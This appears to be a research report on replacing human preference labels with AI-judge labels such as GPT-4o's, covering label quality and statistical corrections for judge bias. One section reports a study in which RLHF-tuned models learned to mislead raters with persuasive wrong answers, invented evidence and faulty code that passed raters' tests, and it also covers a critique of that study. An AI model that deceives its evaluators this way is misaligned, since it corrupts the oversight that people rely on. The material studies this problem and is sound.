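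If a team tunes a model on GPT-4o's labels and the model's benchmark scores rise, the team has good evidence that the winning responses were better on average. The higher scores don't necessarily show that GPT-4o's finer distinctions mattered. The team still doesn't know whether GPT-4o judged the close pairs correctly, or whether a person would have judged them the same way.

Geng and colleagues also analyze a simple mathematical case in which a student model, a simple yes-or-no classifier, learns to prefer one teacher's answers to a weaker teacher's. Let α₀, α_c and α_r measure how closely the student, the preferred teacher and the weaker teacher match the truth, where 1 is a perfect match. In high dimensions and with suitable training settings, the student very probably improves if

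(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀ · s > 0.

The first term is the useful signal, which depends on how the teachers differ, not on how good either one is. The quantity s measures how far that difference pushes the student toward errors it already makes. For most pairs of teachers, s is close to zero when the student has many parameters, so the student still improves even if many individual labels are wrong. A labeling error does harm when it reinforces a fault the student already has. For example, a judge that prefers long answers will make a somewhat wordy student wordier.

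Preference tuning can also greatly exaggerate a small but consistent difference between winning and losing responses. Geng and colleagues tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on pairs in which the winning response had three bold headings and the losing one had two. The model went from an average of 5.9 headings per answer to 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. When the winner had two headings and the loser three, the average fell to 1.1, and when both had three, it barely changed from 5.9. So two labelers can disagree on thousands of pairs without affecting a benchmark average, but a slight, consistent preference in one of them can change the formatting of every answer.

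Tuning on the rule's labels lowered the model's average score on three tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that try to trick a model into breaking its safety restrictions) from 90.1 to 74.7. Tuning on Tülu 3's original data lowered it less, to 79.1. The larger Qwen model was easier to jailbreak than the smaller one, so Geng and colleagues suspect that always preferring its responses hurt safety. A judge that read the responses might have prevented this, but the researchers did not run these safety tests on the model tuned on GPT-4o's relabeled pairs.

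### GPT-4o against edited human labels

Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with human labels on HH-RLHF and the Reddit summaries (TL;DR). They aimed to show that a team can have GPT-4o label every pair and then pay people to correct only the pairs it probably got wrong.

To find those pairs, they trained a reward model on GPT-4o's labels and looked for labels that the model scored as doubtful. They automatically reversed the most extreme of these and replaced the next group with human labels. Then they trained a new reward model on the human labels and GPT-4o's most trustworthy labels, and repeated the process. They used the last reward model to relabel the whole dataset. The researchers took each "human" correction from the existing data, so no new human raters took part.

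Qwen 2.5 3B was tuned with DPO on each set of labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instructed to favor concise answers, then compared the tuned models' outputs with those of the starting model on 4,000 test prompts per dataset.

| Source of the labels | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6% to 7% replaced at random by human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
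| GPT-4o, with 6% to 7% targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels, as edited by the researchers | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| Human labels, original | 51.0% | 59.4% |

The paper's main comparison uses the edited human labels. Xu and colleagues considered many of the original labels mistaken, so they trained a reward model on all of them and reversed those that didn't match its predictions. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. Some of the reversed labels were surely errors, but others probably recorded unusual preferences or choices between responses so close that people would disagree. The edited set therefore reflects what a reward model learned from people more than what each person chose.

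GPT-4o trails the edited labels by 6.5 points on HH-RLHF and 1.0 on TL;DR, but it trails the labels that people actually gave by only 1.8 and 0.2 points.

Even the 1.8 points may be due to chance. GPT-4o agreed with the edited labels about 75% of the time on HH-RLHF, so replacing a random 6% of its labels would have changed only about 1.5% of the training data. Yet the win rate rose by 3.3 points, which suggests that repeating a training run unchanged could move the result by several points.

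GPT-4o's labels and the original human labels appear to have worked about equally well on summaries. Neither seems to have helped much on HH-RLHF, where both win rates are close to 50%. Claude was the only scorer and may share preferences with GPT-4o that people lack, so the study can't show whether people would have noticed a difference.

### A weak teacher in the earlier stage

Some of the apparent benefit of AI labels comes from a different part of training. Before preference tuning, a model usually goes through supervised tuning, in which it imitates example answers from a "teacher". Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that the example answers in popular open datasets came from GPT-3.5, while the preference labels came from the stronger GPT-4.

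A model trained this way first imitates a weaker system and then receives corrections from a better one. If it improves in the second stage, the cause could be preference learning itself or the switch to supervision from GPT-4. Comparing the model before and after preference tuning can't show which, because the method and the source of supervision changed together.

To separate them, Sharma and colleagues used the same prompts with GPT-4 as the teacher. They compared three ways of training a range of open models:

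- The model imitates GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts.
- The model imitates GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then learns from GPT-4's preference labels on the other 90%, using DPO.
- The model imitates GPT-4's answers to all the prompts, with no preference labels.

With GPT-3.5 as the teacher, GPT-4's labels usually raised the win rate on AlpacaEval by more than ten points. But simply imitating GPT-4's answers did as well or better for every model tested. When GPT-4 was both the teacher and the labeler, the preference stage added little or nothing. The pattern was the same with Claude in place of GPT-4.

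This result is hard to interpret because GPT-4 both gave the labels and judged the outcome, using the same prompt. That should have helped the models tuned on its labels, which makes their failure to pull ahead more striking. However, Li and colleagues later found that judges favor models trained on text the judges wrote much more strongly than models tuned on the judges' labels. GPT-4 may therefore have overrated the models that imitated its answers, and nobody can tell which bias was larger without human scores.

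Sharma and colleagues used no human labels and warn against extending their conclusion to RLHF. GPT-4 can write a good answer about as easily as it can recognize one, whereas people often recognize good answers that they lack the time or knowledge to write. A finding such as "the preference stage is unnecessary" could therefore hold for a pipeline built on GPT-4 but not for one built on people.

A weak teacher distorts the comparison less when only the labeler changes, because both models start from the same model. Lee and colleagues' starting model for summaries was trained on summaries Reddit users wrote of their own posts. Human raters preferred the tuned models' summaries to these originals about 80% of the time, whichever labels the models had learned from. The low starting point probably inflated both models' gains, but it doesn't explain why the two performed about equally well.

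The starting model can matter far more than the data. When Sharma and colleagues tuned Llama 7B and Mistral 7B on each other's preference data, Llama scored 45.0% on its own data and 47.6% on Mistral's, while Mistral scored 71.1% on its own and 68.5% on Llama's. Exchanging the data changed each model's score by 2.6 points, but the two models were 23.5 points apart on either dataset.

### Comparing whole datasets

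Researchers who prefer AI labels can also point to Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, who tuned Tülu 2 13B, an open model, on 14 preference datasets and found that synthetic ones generally worked best. These datasets differ in their prompts, responses, size and rating method as well as in who labeled them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the labels. Some of the averages over the study's six categories of benchmarks are:

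| Preference data | Labeler | Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 61.0 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 158,530 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 58.0 |
| UltraFeedback, three smaller subsets | GPT-4 | 10,000 each | 57.3 to 58.1 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4's labels | GPT-4 | 19,465 | 56.9 |
| No preference tuning | None | 0 | 56.8 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | People | 9,686 | 56.2 |
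| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | People | 20,465 | 54.7 |

UltraFeedback leads the best human dataset by 2.9 points, but much of that lead seems to come from the dataset's size. When Ivison and colleagues cut it to subsets of 10,000 pairs, the average score fell to between 57.3 and 58.1, about the same as for the human-labeled HelpSteer. Each subset contained responses from only one group of models, so size may not be the only reason for the drop.

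The rating method also matters. Choosing winners by averaging GPT-4's ratings for separate qualities, such as honesty and helpfulness, gave an average of 61.0, compared with 60.3 when using GPT-4's single overall rating of the same responses. HelpSteer's human raters also scored separate qualities, which may help explain why such a small dataset did so well.

The two AlpacaFarm datasets come closest to differing only in who labeled them. The GPT-4-labeled dataset scored 0.7 points higher than the human-labeled one, but it had twice as many pairs. Its largest advantage was in instruction following, a category that includes two benchmarks scored by an LLM judge.

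Chatbot Arena's average is low because of one category, safety. After tuning on its votes, the model's safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3, while its instruction-following score rose from 44.2 to 50.8, the highest for any human dataset. Without the safety category, Chatbot Arena would rank fourth among the 14 datasets instead of thirteenth. Ivison and colleagues infer that the site's volunteers generally preferred more toxic answers. If so, the safety score fell because the model learned the volunteers' preferences, which a developer may have good reason not to want. The benchmark average measures how well a dataset serves the developer's goals, so a dataset can score badly even if it records its raters' preferences accurately.

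## Testing whether a result would hold with human raters

A few hundred human labels on an experiment's own outputs are often enough to tell whether a result would hold with human raters. This is useful because few research groups can afford to run a whole experiment twice, once with human labels and once with a judge's. The check assumes that human labels are the standard and that the judge only approximates them. In experiments that study the mistakes people make, a more accurate judge can be a worse substitute because it makes fewer of them.

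### When human mistakes are the subject

A model tuned on human approval may learn to flatter raters or to argue persuasively for wrong answers. Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly, and raters approve 90% of those correct answers, both before and after tuning. They approve 40% of its wrong answers before tuning and 65% afterwards, because the wrong answers have become more convincing. The overall approval rate then rises from 65% to 77.5%, although the model's accuracy has not changed.

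If a judge replaced the raters and approved only 5% of wrong answers at either stage, its approval rate would be 47.5% both times, and the experiment would not show the effect. A judge that was easier to fool might show some effect, but that effect would measure how easily the judge is fooled.

In the best-known human study of this problem, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used PPO to tune a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer questions about long stories and a DeepSeek model of the same size to write programs. For the stories, they used two reward models, one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and the other on people's earlier evaluations of similar arguments. For programming, the reward was whether the program passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

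People then judged 250 questions per dataset without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after tuning. The 35 raters for the stories were hired through the freelance site Upwork. They saw the passage and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. The ten raters for the programs, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

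| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Raters' error rate, before and after tuning | Wrong answers approved, before and after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Stories, earlier evaluations | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

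The models' actual accuracy barely improved. With the second reward, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time on a two-way question, which is worse than chance. Raters didn't put less effort into judging the tuned models' output. They used the full three minutes on the stories in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

The tuned model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote. GPT-4o can read a whole story in seconds and has no deadline, so this study would probably have found a smaller effect with GPT-4o as the rater.

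### Doubts about the cause

Later work questions whether ordinary RLHF produced these misleading models. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories, which average about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500 during training. GPT-4o judged that in 86% to 88% of the examples, the shortened story lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story. Because the model under training usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognize one, training could only teach the model to sound plausible.

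Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three set-ups, the stories with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both models the full story, switched to Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during tuning, whereas in the original study it had stayed near 50%. When they went back to the shortened stories, the newer model did little better than guessing, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original pattern depended on more than the missing text.

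The original team told Chandna and colleagues that the limited information was deliberate, since human evaluators often have limited information too, but the paper doesn't mention this. The critique is also incomplete, because it did not rerun the human evaluation or retrain the models for the other two set-ups. The raters' errors still measure how people responded to these particular models, but the critique undermines the claim that a standard training procedure leads to such models. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that this has happened in commercial products trained on their users' feedback.

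What raters believe can affect their labels too. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car choosing between a short road along a cliff and a longer, safer one. A rater who trusts the car's driving will prefer the short road, and a rater who doesn't will prefer the long one. Both preferences are sensible given what each rater believes, but if the car turns out to drive badly, the trusting rater's labels will teach it to take the cliff road. In the paper's human study, changing what raters believed about the system's abilities significantly changed their preferences. GPT-4o may respond differently to the same information, so an experiment on how instructions influence raters needs human ones.

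### When a simulated mistake is a fair stand-in

Researchers can also build human-like mistakes into a substitute. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) uses small language models as unreliable supervisors to test whether preference tuning still works when a task is too hard for the people supervising it.

A small model first wrote example answers, many of them wrong, and a larger model learned to imitate them. A second small model then compared pairs of the larger model's answers, and the larger model learned from those labels through DPO. The small models had 2 or 7 billion parameters, and the larger models had 7 or 70 billion. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries, and following instructions while refusing unsafe ones.

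The larger models ended up more accurate than the small ones they had imitated, but DPO then added little or nothing, and sometimes made them worse. This was in large part because the comparison labels were unreliable. When the winners in the mathematics task were chosen with an answer key instead, DPO improved the same starting model. With unreliable labels, a low β led to overoptimization. A high β prevented this by keeping the model close to its starting point, which also stopped it from unlearning the mistakes it had copied.

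Ye and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to improve the training examples. The supervisor chooses between an original example answer and a new one from the trained model. Each round, the method replaces up to 15% of the examples with new answers that the supervisor preferred, then trains a fresh model on the updated set. This beat DPO in all four combinations of task and model.

They then repeated the experiment with human workers from an online platform, who had only one to two minutes to write each example answer and 30 seconds to a minute to make each comparison. This time DPO did help. The 70-billion-parameter model improved quickly and then leveled off with a low β, and improved slowly with a high β. The new method still did better, as scored by GPT-4o.

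Ye and colleagues note that these results most resemble their simulation with bad example answers and *reliable* comparisons. Everyday instructions were apparently easy enough to compare in under a minute. The human study therefore doesn't confirm the finding that DPO stops helping, which comes from the small models. That finding may still hold for people on tasks that are too hard for them, which this study did not test.

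The programming reward in Wen and colleagues' study shows how to build a better stand-in for human raters. The researchers first watched their raters work and found that the raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward used the two easiest tests. The team later compared the reward with the raters' verdicts and found a correlation of 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two raters. The full set of tests, which defines whether a program is correct, predicted the raters' verdicts less well, with a correlation of 0.49.

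Simulated mistakes are a fair substitute for human mistakes if they occur on the same answers and err in the same direction. Randomly flipping labels at the human error rate would not favor persuasive wrong answers, so a model could not learn persuasion from those flips. A small model's mistakes do follow a pattern, but people need to label some of the same answers before anyone can know whether human mistakes follow it too.

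### Correcting a win rate with a small human sample

Where human preference is the standard, a small set of human labels can correct the judge's result. Statisticians call the method prediction-powered inference, and for a win rate it takes one line:

corrected win rate = judge's rate on all comparisons + average of (human − judge) on the shared sample

"Human" and "judge" are each 1 if that rater picks the tuned model's response and 0 otherwise. The shared sample is a random set of comparisons that both raters have labeled.

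In an invented example, GPT-4o gives a tuned model a 58% win rate on 5,000 comparisons. The team has people label 300 others, which GPT-4o also labels. On these 300, GPT-4o gives the model 57% and people give it 50%:

| | People pick the tuned model | People pick the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o picks the tuned model | 108 | 63 |
| GPT-4o picks the reference model | 42 | 87 |

GPT-4o's labels overstate the win rate by 7 points. Correcting for this lowers the win rate from 58%, which looked like a clear win, to 51%, which is close to a tie.

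The correction is only as precise as the small sample. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance, which in this notation is

p(1 − p)/N + [D − (h − j)²]/n

where p is the judge's win rate on all N comparisons, D is the share of the n shared comparisons on which the two disagree, and h and j are the human and judge win rates there. The first term is 0.58 × 0.42 / 5,000, or about 0.00005. The second is (0.35 − 0.07²) / 300, or about 0.00115. The square root of the sum gives a standard error of 3.5 percentage points.

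The 300 human labels alone give 50% with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 300), or 2.9 points, so the team would have had a more precise answer without GPT-4o. The difference between the two raters is noisier than the human labels because each disagreement enters the average as +1 or −1, and the raters disagreed on 105 of the 300 pairs.

With win rates near 50%, this simple correction helps only if the judge and the human rater disagree on fewer than about a quarter of the pairs. In AlpacaFarm, two people disagreed on about a third. A judge could therefore agree with a human rater as often as another person does and still disagree too often for the correction to help.

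### Giving the judge less weight

A small change to the formula prevents the judge from making the estimate less precise:

corrected win rate = human rate on the shared sample + λ × (judge's rate on all comparisons − judge's rate on the shared sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the simple correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value depends on how closely the judge's choices track people's. In the example it is about 0.29, so the estimate is 50 + 0.29 × (58 − 57), or 50.3%, with a standard error of about 2.8 points. To get the same precision from people alone, the team would need about 328 human labels, so the 5,000 judge labels add as much precision as about 28 more human labels would.

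A judge that agreed with people on 90% of pairs would be far more useful, even if it were still 7 points too generous:

| | 65% agreement | 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error, 300 human labels alone | 2.9 points | 2.9 points |
| Standard error, simple correction | 3.5 points | 1.9 points |
| Standard error, best weighting | 2.8 points | 1.8 points |
| Best value of λ | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| Human labels that the 5,000 judge labels are worth | 28 | 480 |

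The first column is closer to what researchers can expect for chat responses. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) applied a correction of this kind to human preference data, using GPT-5.2, a much newer model than GPT-4o, as the judge. GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68% of comparisons.

Chen and colleagues tried several corrections on real votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using 414 to 494 votes per pair, and treated a random tenth of the votes as the human sample. Across 1,000 random splits, they recorded how often a 90% interval contained the win rate from all the human votes.

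Without correction, how often the judges' intervals contained the human figure ranged from nearly always to never. For the comparison with Qwen3-235B, neither judge's interval contained it in any of the 1,000 splits. With the weighted correction, the intervals contained it about 90% of the time, as they should, but they were 27 to 30 points wide. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human votes alone would give an interval of about 24 to 26 points, so the judges seem to have added almost nothing to the human sample.

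An older correction, known as Rogan–Gladen, works backwards from the judge's two error rates. In the invented example, GPT-4o picks the tuned model in 72% of the pairs where people do, and the reference model in 58% of the pairs where people do. The formula is

(0.58 + 0.58 − 1) / (0.72 + 0.58 − 1) = 0.16 / 0.30 = 53%

where the first 0.58 is the judge's overall win rate for the model. Dividing by a number as small as 0.30 magnifies every sampling error, and the standard error comes to more than 9 points. On the Chatbot Arena data, this method's intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, which is no use to anyone.

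All of these methods require the shared sample to be random. A team can't use only the pairs that were hard for the judge, as RLTHF did when it chose labels to correct, unless it adjusts for each pair's chance of selection. Nor can it reuse a correction estimated for another model, because the judge may overrate one model by 7 points and underrate the next by 3.

### The limit on what judge labels can add

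In the example, labeling more pairs with GPT-4o would barely help. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that, however many judge labels a team collects, no unbiased correction of this kind can make n human labels worth more than

n / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. At 65% agreement ρ is about 0.30, so 300 human labels can never be worth more than 330. At 90% agreement ρ is about 0.81 and the ceiling is about 860.

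Their best-known result concerns models that are better than the judge. If the judge's agreement rate is no higher than the evaluated model's own score, ρ² is at most one half, so judge labels can at most double the value of the human ones. Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly and the judge grades 90% of its answers correctly. The team needs to find the model's rare failures, but the judge's mistakes are twice as common. A more capable judge raises the limit, to a factor of four if it makes half as many mistakes as the model.

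This factor-of-two limit doesn't apply directly to a close contest between two chat models, because the win rate is near 50% and any useful judge agrees with people more often than that. The general formula still applies and is nearly as strict. A judge with no overall bias must agree with people about 85% of the time to double the value of the human labels.

Dorner and colleagues also calculated the ceiling for real data. When GPT-4 judged the six models in the original MT-Bench study, the ceiling came close to two in some cases but never reached it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the ceiling exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts raised the ceiling somewhat.

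The same paper shows that, without correction, a judge with agreement rate r can be wrong about a model's score by as much as 1 − r in either direction. In the worst case, it overrates one model and underrates another by that amount, so at 85% agreement a researcher could be certain of the order of two models only if their true scores differed by more than 30 points. Real judges are rarely that bad, and the high rank correlation in AlpacaFarm shows that a ranking can be mostly correct despite considerable error. But leading models often differ by only two or three points, so much smaller errors could still reverse their order.

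An example with GPT-4 and MMLU shows how the ranking of models can reverse completely. Dorner and colleagues simulated a series of better and better models by correcting more and more of the mistakes in Claude Sonnet's answers. When GPT-4's answers served as the answer key, the better models scored lower. GPT-4 was right on 84% of the questions, but it shared so many of Claude's mistakes that correcting them reduced the overall match with its answers.

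The budget for a preference experiment is therefore best spent on human comparisons. At the prices given at the start of this report, 300 human comparisons cost from about $90 with crowdworkers to $6,000 with a professional firm. You need about 400 to distinguish a 55% win rate from 50% with reasonable confidence, and judging thousands more pairs with GPT-4o would not reduce that number by much.

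### Correction during training

Correcting the final score doesn't repair a model that has already learned from biased labels. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, moved the correction into training. They worked with image generators, where people and a judge choose between two pictures for the same prompt. Their method, DeDPO, minimizes

average loss with the judge's labels on all pairs + average of (loss with the human label − loss with the judge's label) on the human-labeled pairs

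This has the same form as the corrected win rate but uses DPO's training loss instead of the verdict. If people label a random subset, the judge's errors cancel on average, no matter how inaccurate the judge is.

In practice, the method exaggerates each correction. Write a label as 1 for the second picture and 0 for the first. If the judge says 0 and a person says 1, ordinary training would just replace the 0 with a 1. With a quarter of the pairs labeled by people, the formula raises the target to 4, because that one correction has to stand for the similar mistakes in pairs that no person saw. (The experiments drew human-labeled and judge-labeled pairs in equal numbers, which lowers the target to 2.)

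Pham and colleagues tuned two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, SD 1.5 and SDXL, on 5,000 pairs from each of two datasets. People had labeled 1,250 of the pairs, and Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that can read images, labeled the other 3,750. The table gives the results on PickScore, a reward model trained on human choices between images:

| Training labels | Pick-a-Pic, SD 1.5 | Pick-a-Pic, SDXL | HPD, SD 1.5 | HPD, SDXL |
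|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 | 21.61 | 22.48 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 Qwen, uncorrected | 21.71 | 22.61 | 21.69 | 22.52 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 Qwen, corrected | 21.91 | 22.83 | 21.71 | 22.55 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 | 21.61 | 22.53 |

On Pick-a-Pic, adding Qwen's uncorrected labels made little difference, but adding corrected ones gave the same score as using four times as many human labels. On HPD the correction added almost nothing, probably because Qwen already agreed with people on 93% of those pairs, compared with 83% on Pick-a-Pic. Quadrupling the human labels left PickScore unchanged for SD 1.5 on HPD, which is a reason to be cautious about that measure.

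PickScore wasn't independent of the data either, because the researchers had used it to choose the 5,000 pairs, although they report that the advantage persisted with a random selection. The more convincing evidence is therefore a blind comparison in which about 20 people judged around 800 pairs of images. Excluding ties, they preferred the corrected model to the uncorrected one 54.1% of the time overall (95% interval 50.4% to 57.7%) and 57.3% of the time for visual quality.

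The human raters also preferred the model trained on 5,000 human labels to the corrected one, by 54.0% to 46.0% overall. That margin is small and only just significant, but the two models had scored equally on PickScore. Correction recovered part of the benefit that the missing human labels would have added.

The judge also has to be independent of the human sample. If it was trained on those 1,250 labels, its own labels will match them, and the correction will shrink toward zero while the errors on other pairs remain. Pham and colleagues call this double-dipping. When the image generator labeled its own training pairs, correction raised PickScore only from 21.79 to 21.84. GPT-4o would normally be independent, since a team can't retrain it on the human labels by accident, but putting human-labeled examples in its prompt and then using the same examples for the correction would cause the same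 problem.

Nobody has yet shown that DeDPO works for text with GPT-4o as the judge. Pham and colleagues compared it with a related method designed for language models, which scored slightly lower (21.85 against 21.91) and took more than twice as long to train. DeDPO's mathematics doesn't depend on images, so it is worth trying on a dataset like Tülu 3's, where a few thousand human labels would cover only a small fraction of the 271,000 pairs.

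### What a paper should report

According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines either treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or rely on rough fixes such as combining several prompts. Readers of a paper that uses such a pipeline can't tell how much the result would have differed with human raters, but they could estimate it if the paper reported a few details.

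The first is the exact judge, including the dated snapshot, the full prompt, the settings, and how the pipeline handled order and ties. In their critique, Chandna and colleagues name gpt-4o-2024-11-20 and print the prompt they gave it. These details matter most when the judge rates responses one at a time, as in Tülu 3. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warned that such scores are likely to shift more than pairwise choices if the judge changes.

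Authors should also publish every label the judge produces. This is urgent with GPT-4o because OpenAI will withdraw the model within years. The corrections above need the judge's stored labels but not access to the model, so another team could still collect 300 human labels years from now and correct the original result.

The human check should use a random sample of the experiment's own outputs, taken from the final models. MT-Bench agreement rates were measured on different questions and models, and often with a different judge. Tuning also changes the responses, so a check made before training may not apply to the final models. The most useful way to report the check is as a table of four counts, like the one in the invented example. A reader can use those counts (108, 63, 42 and 87) to calculate the agreement rate, kappa, the direction of the bias and the corrected win rate. The 65% agreement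 rate alone is not enough to calculate the other three.

Papers also need to describe the raters, because correction moves a result toward the preferences of the people in the sample, including their mistakes. If Wen and colleagues had corrected a judge with their raters' verdicts, the corrected score would have credited the model for its persuasive wrong answers. They did report what readers need to interpret those verdicts, including where they found the raters, the time limits and the pay ($3 for a correct decision about a story and $1.50 for a wrong one). Researchers should also report any screening, since removing raters who disagree with the judge raises the agreement rate. They should include the instructions too, because Dandekar and colleagues found that what raters believe about a system affects their choices.

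Finally, the scorer should be independent of the labeler. An answer key is best where one exists. For open-ended responses, a judge from another model family is better than the labeler itself, but models from different families can have the same biases, so the judge's verdicts also need to be compared with a sample of human labels. With that sample, even the labeler's own verdicts can give an unbiased win rate, because the human labels correct for its errors on average. But the verdicts may add little information. If tuning has taught the model to exploit the judge, the judge will approve nearly everything the model writes, its verdicts will have almost no correlation with people's, and the corrected estimate will depend almost entirely on the 300 human labels.
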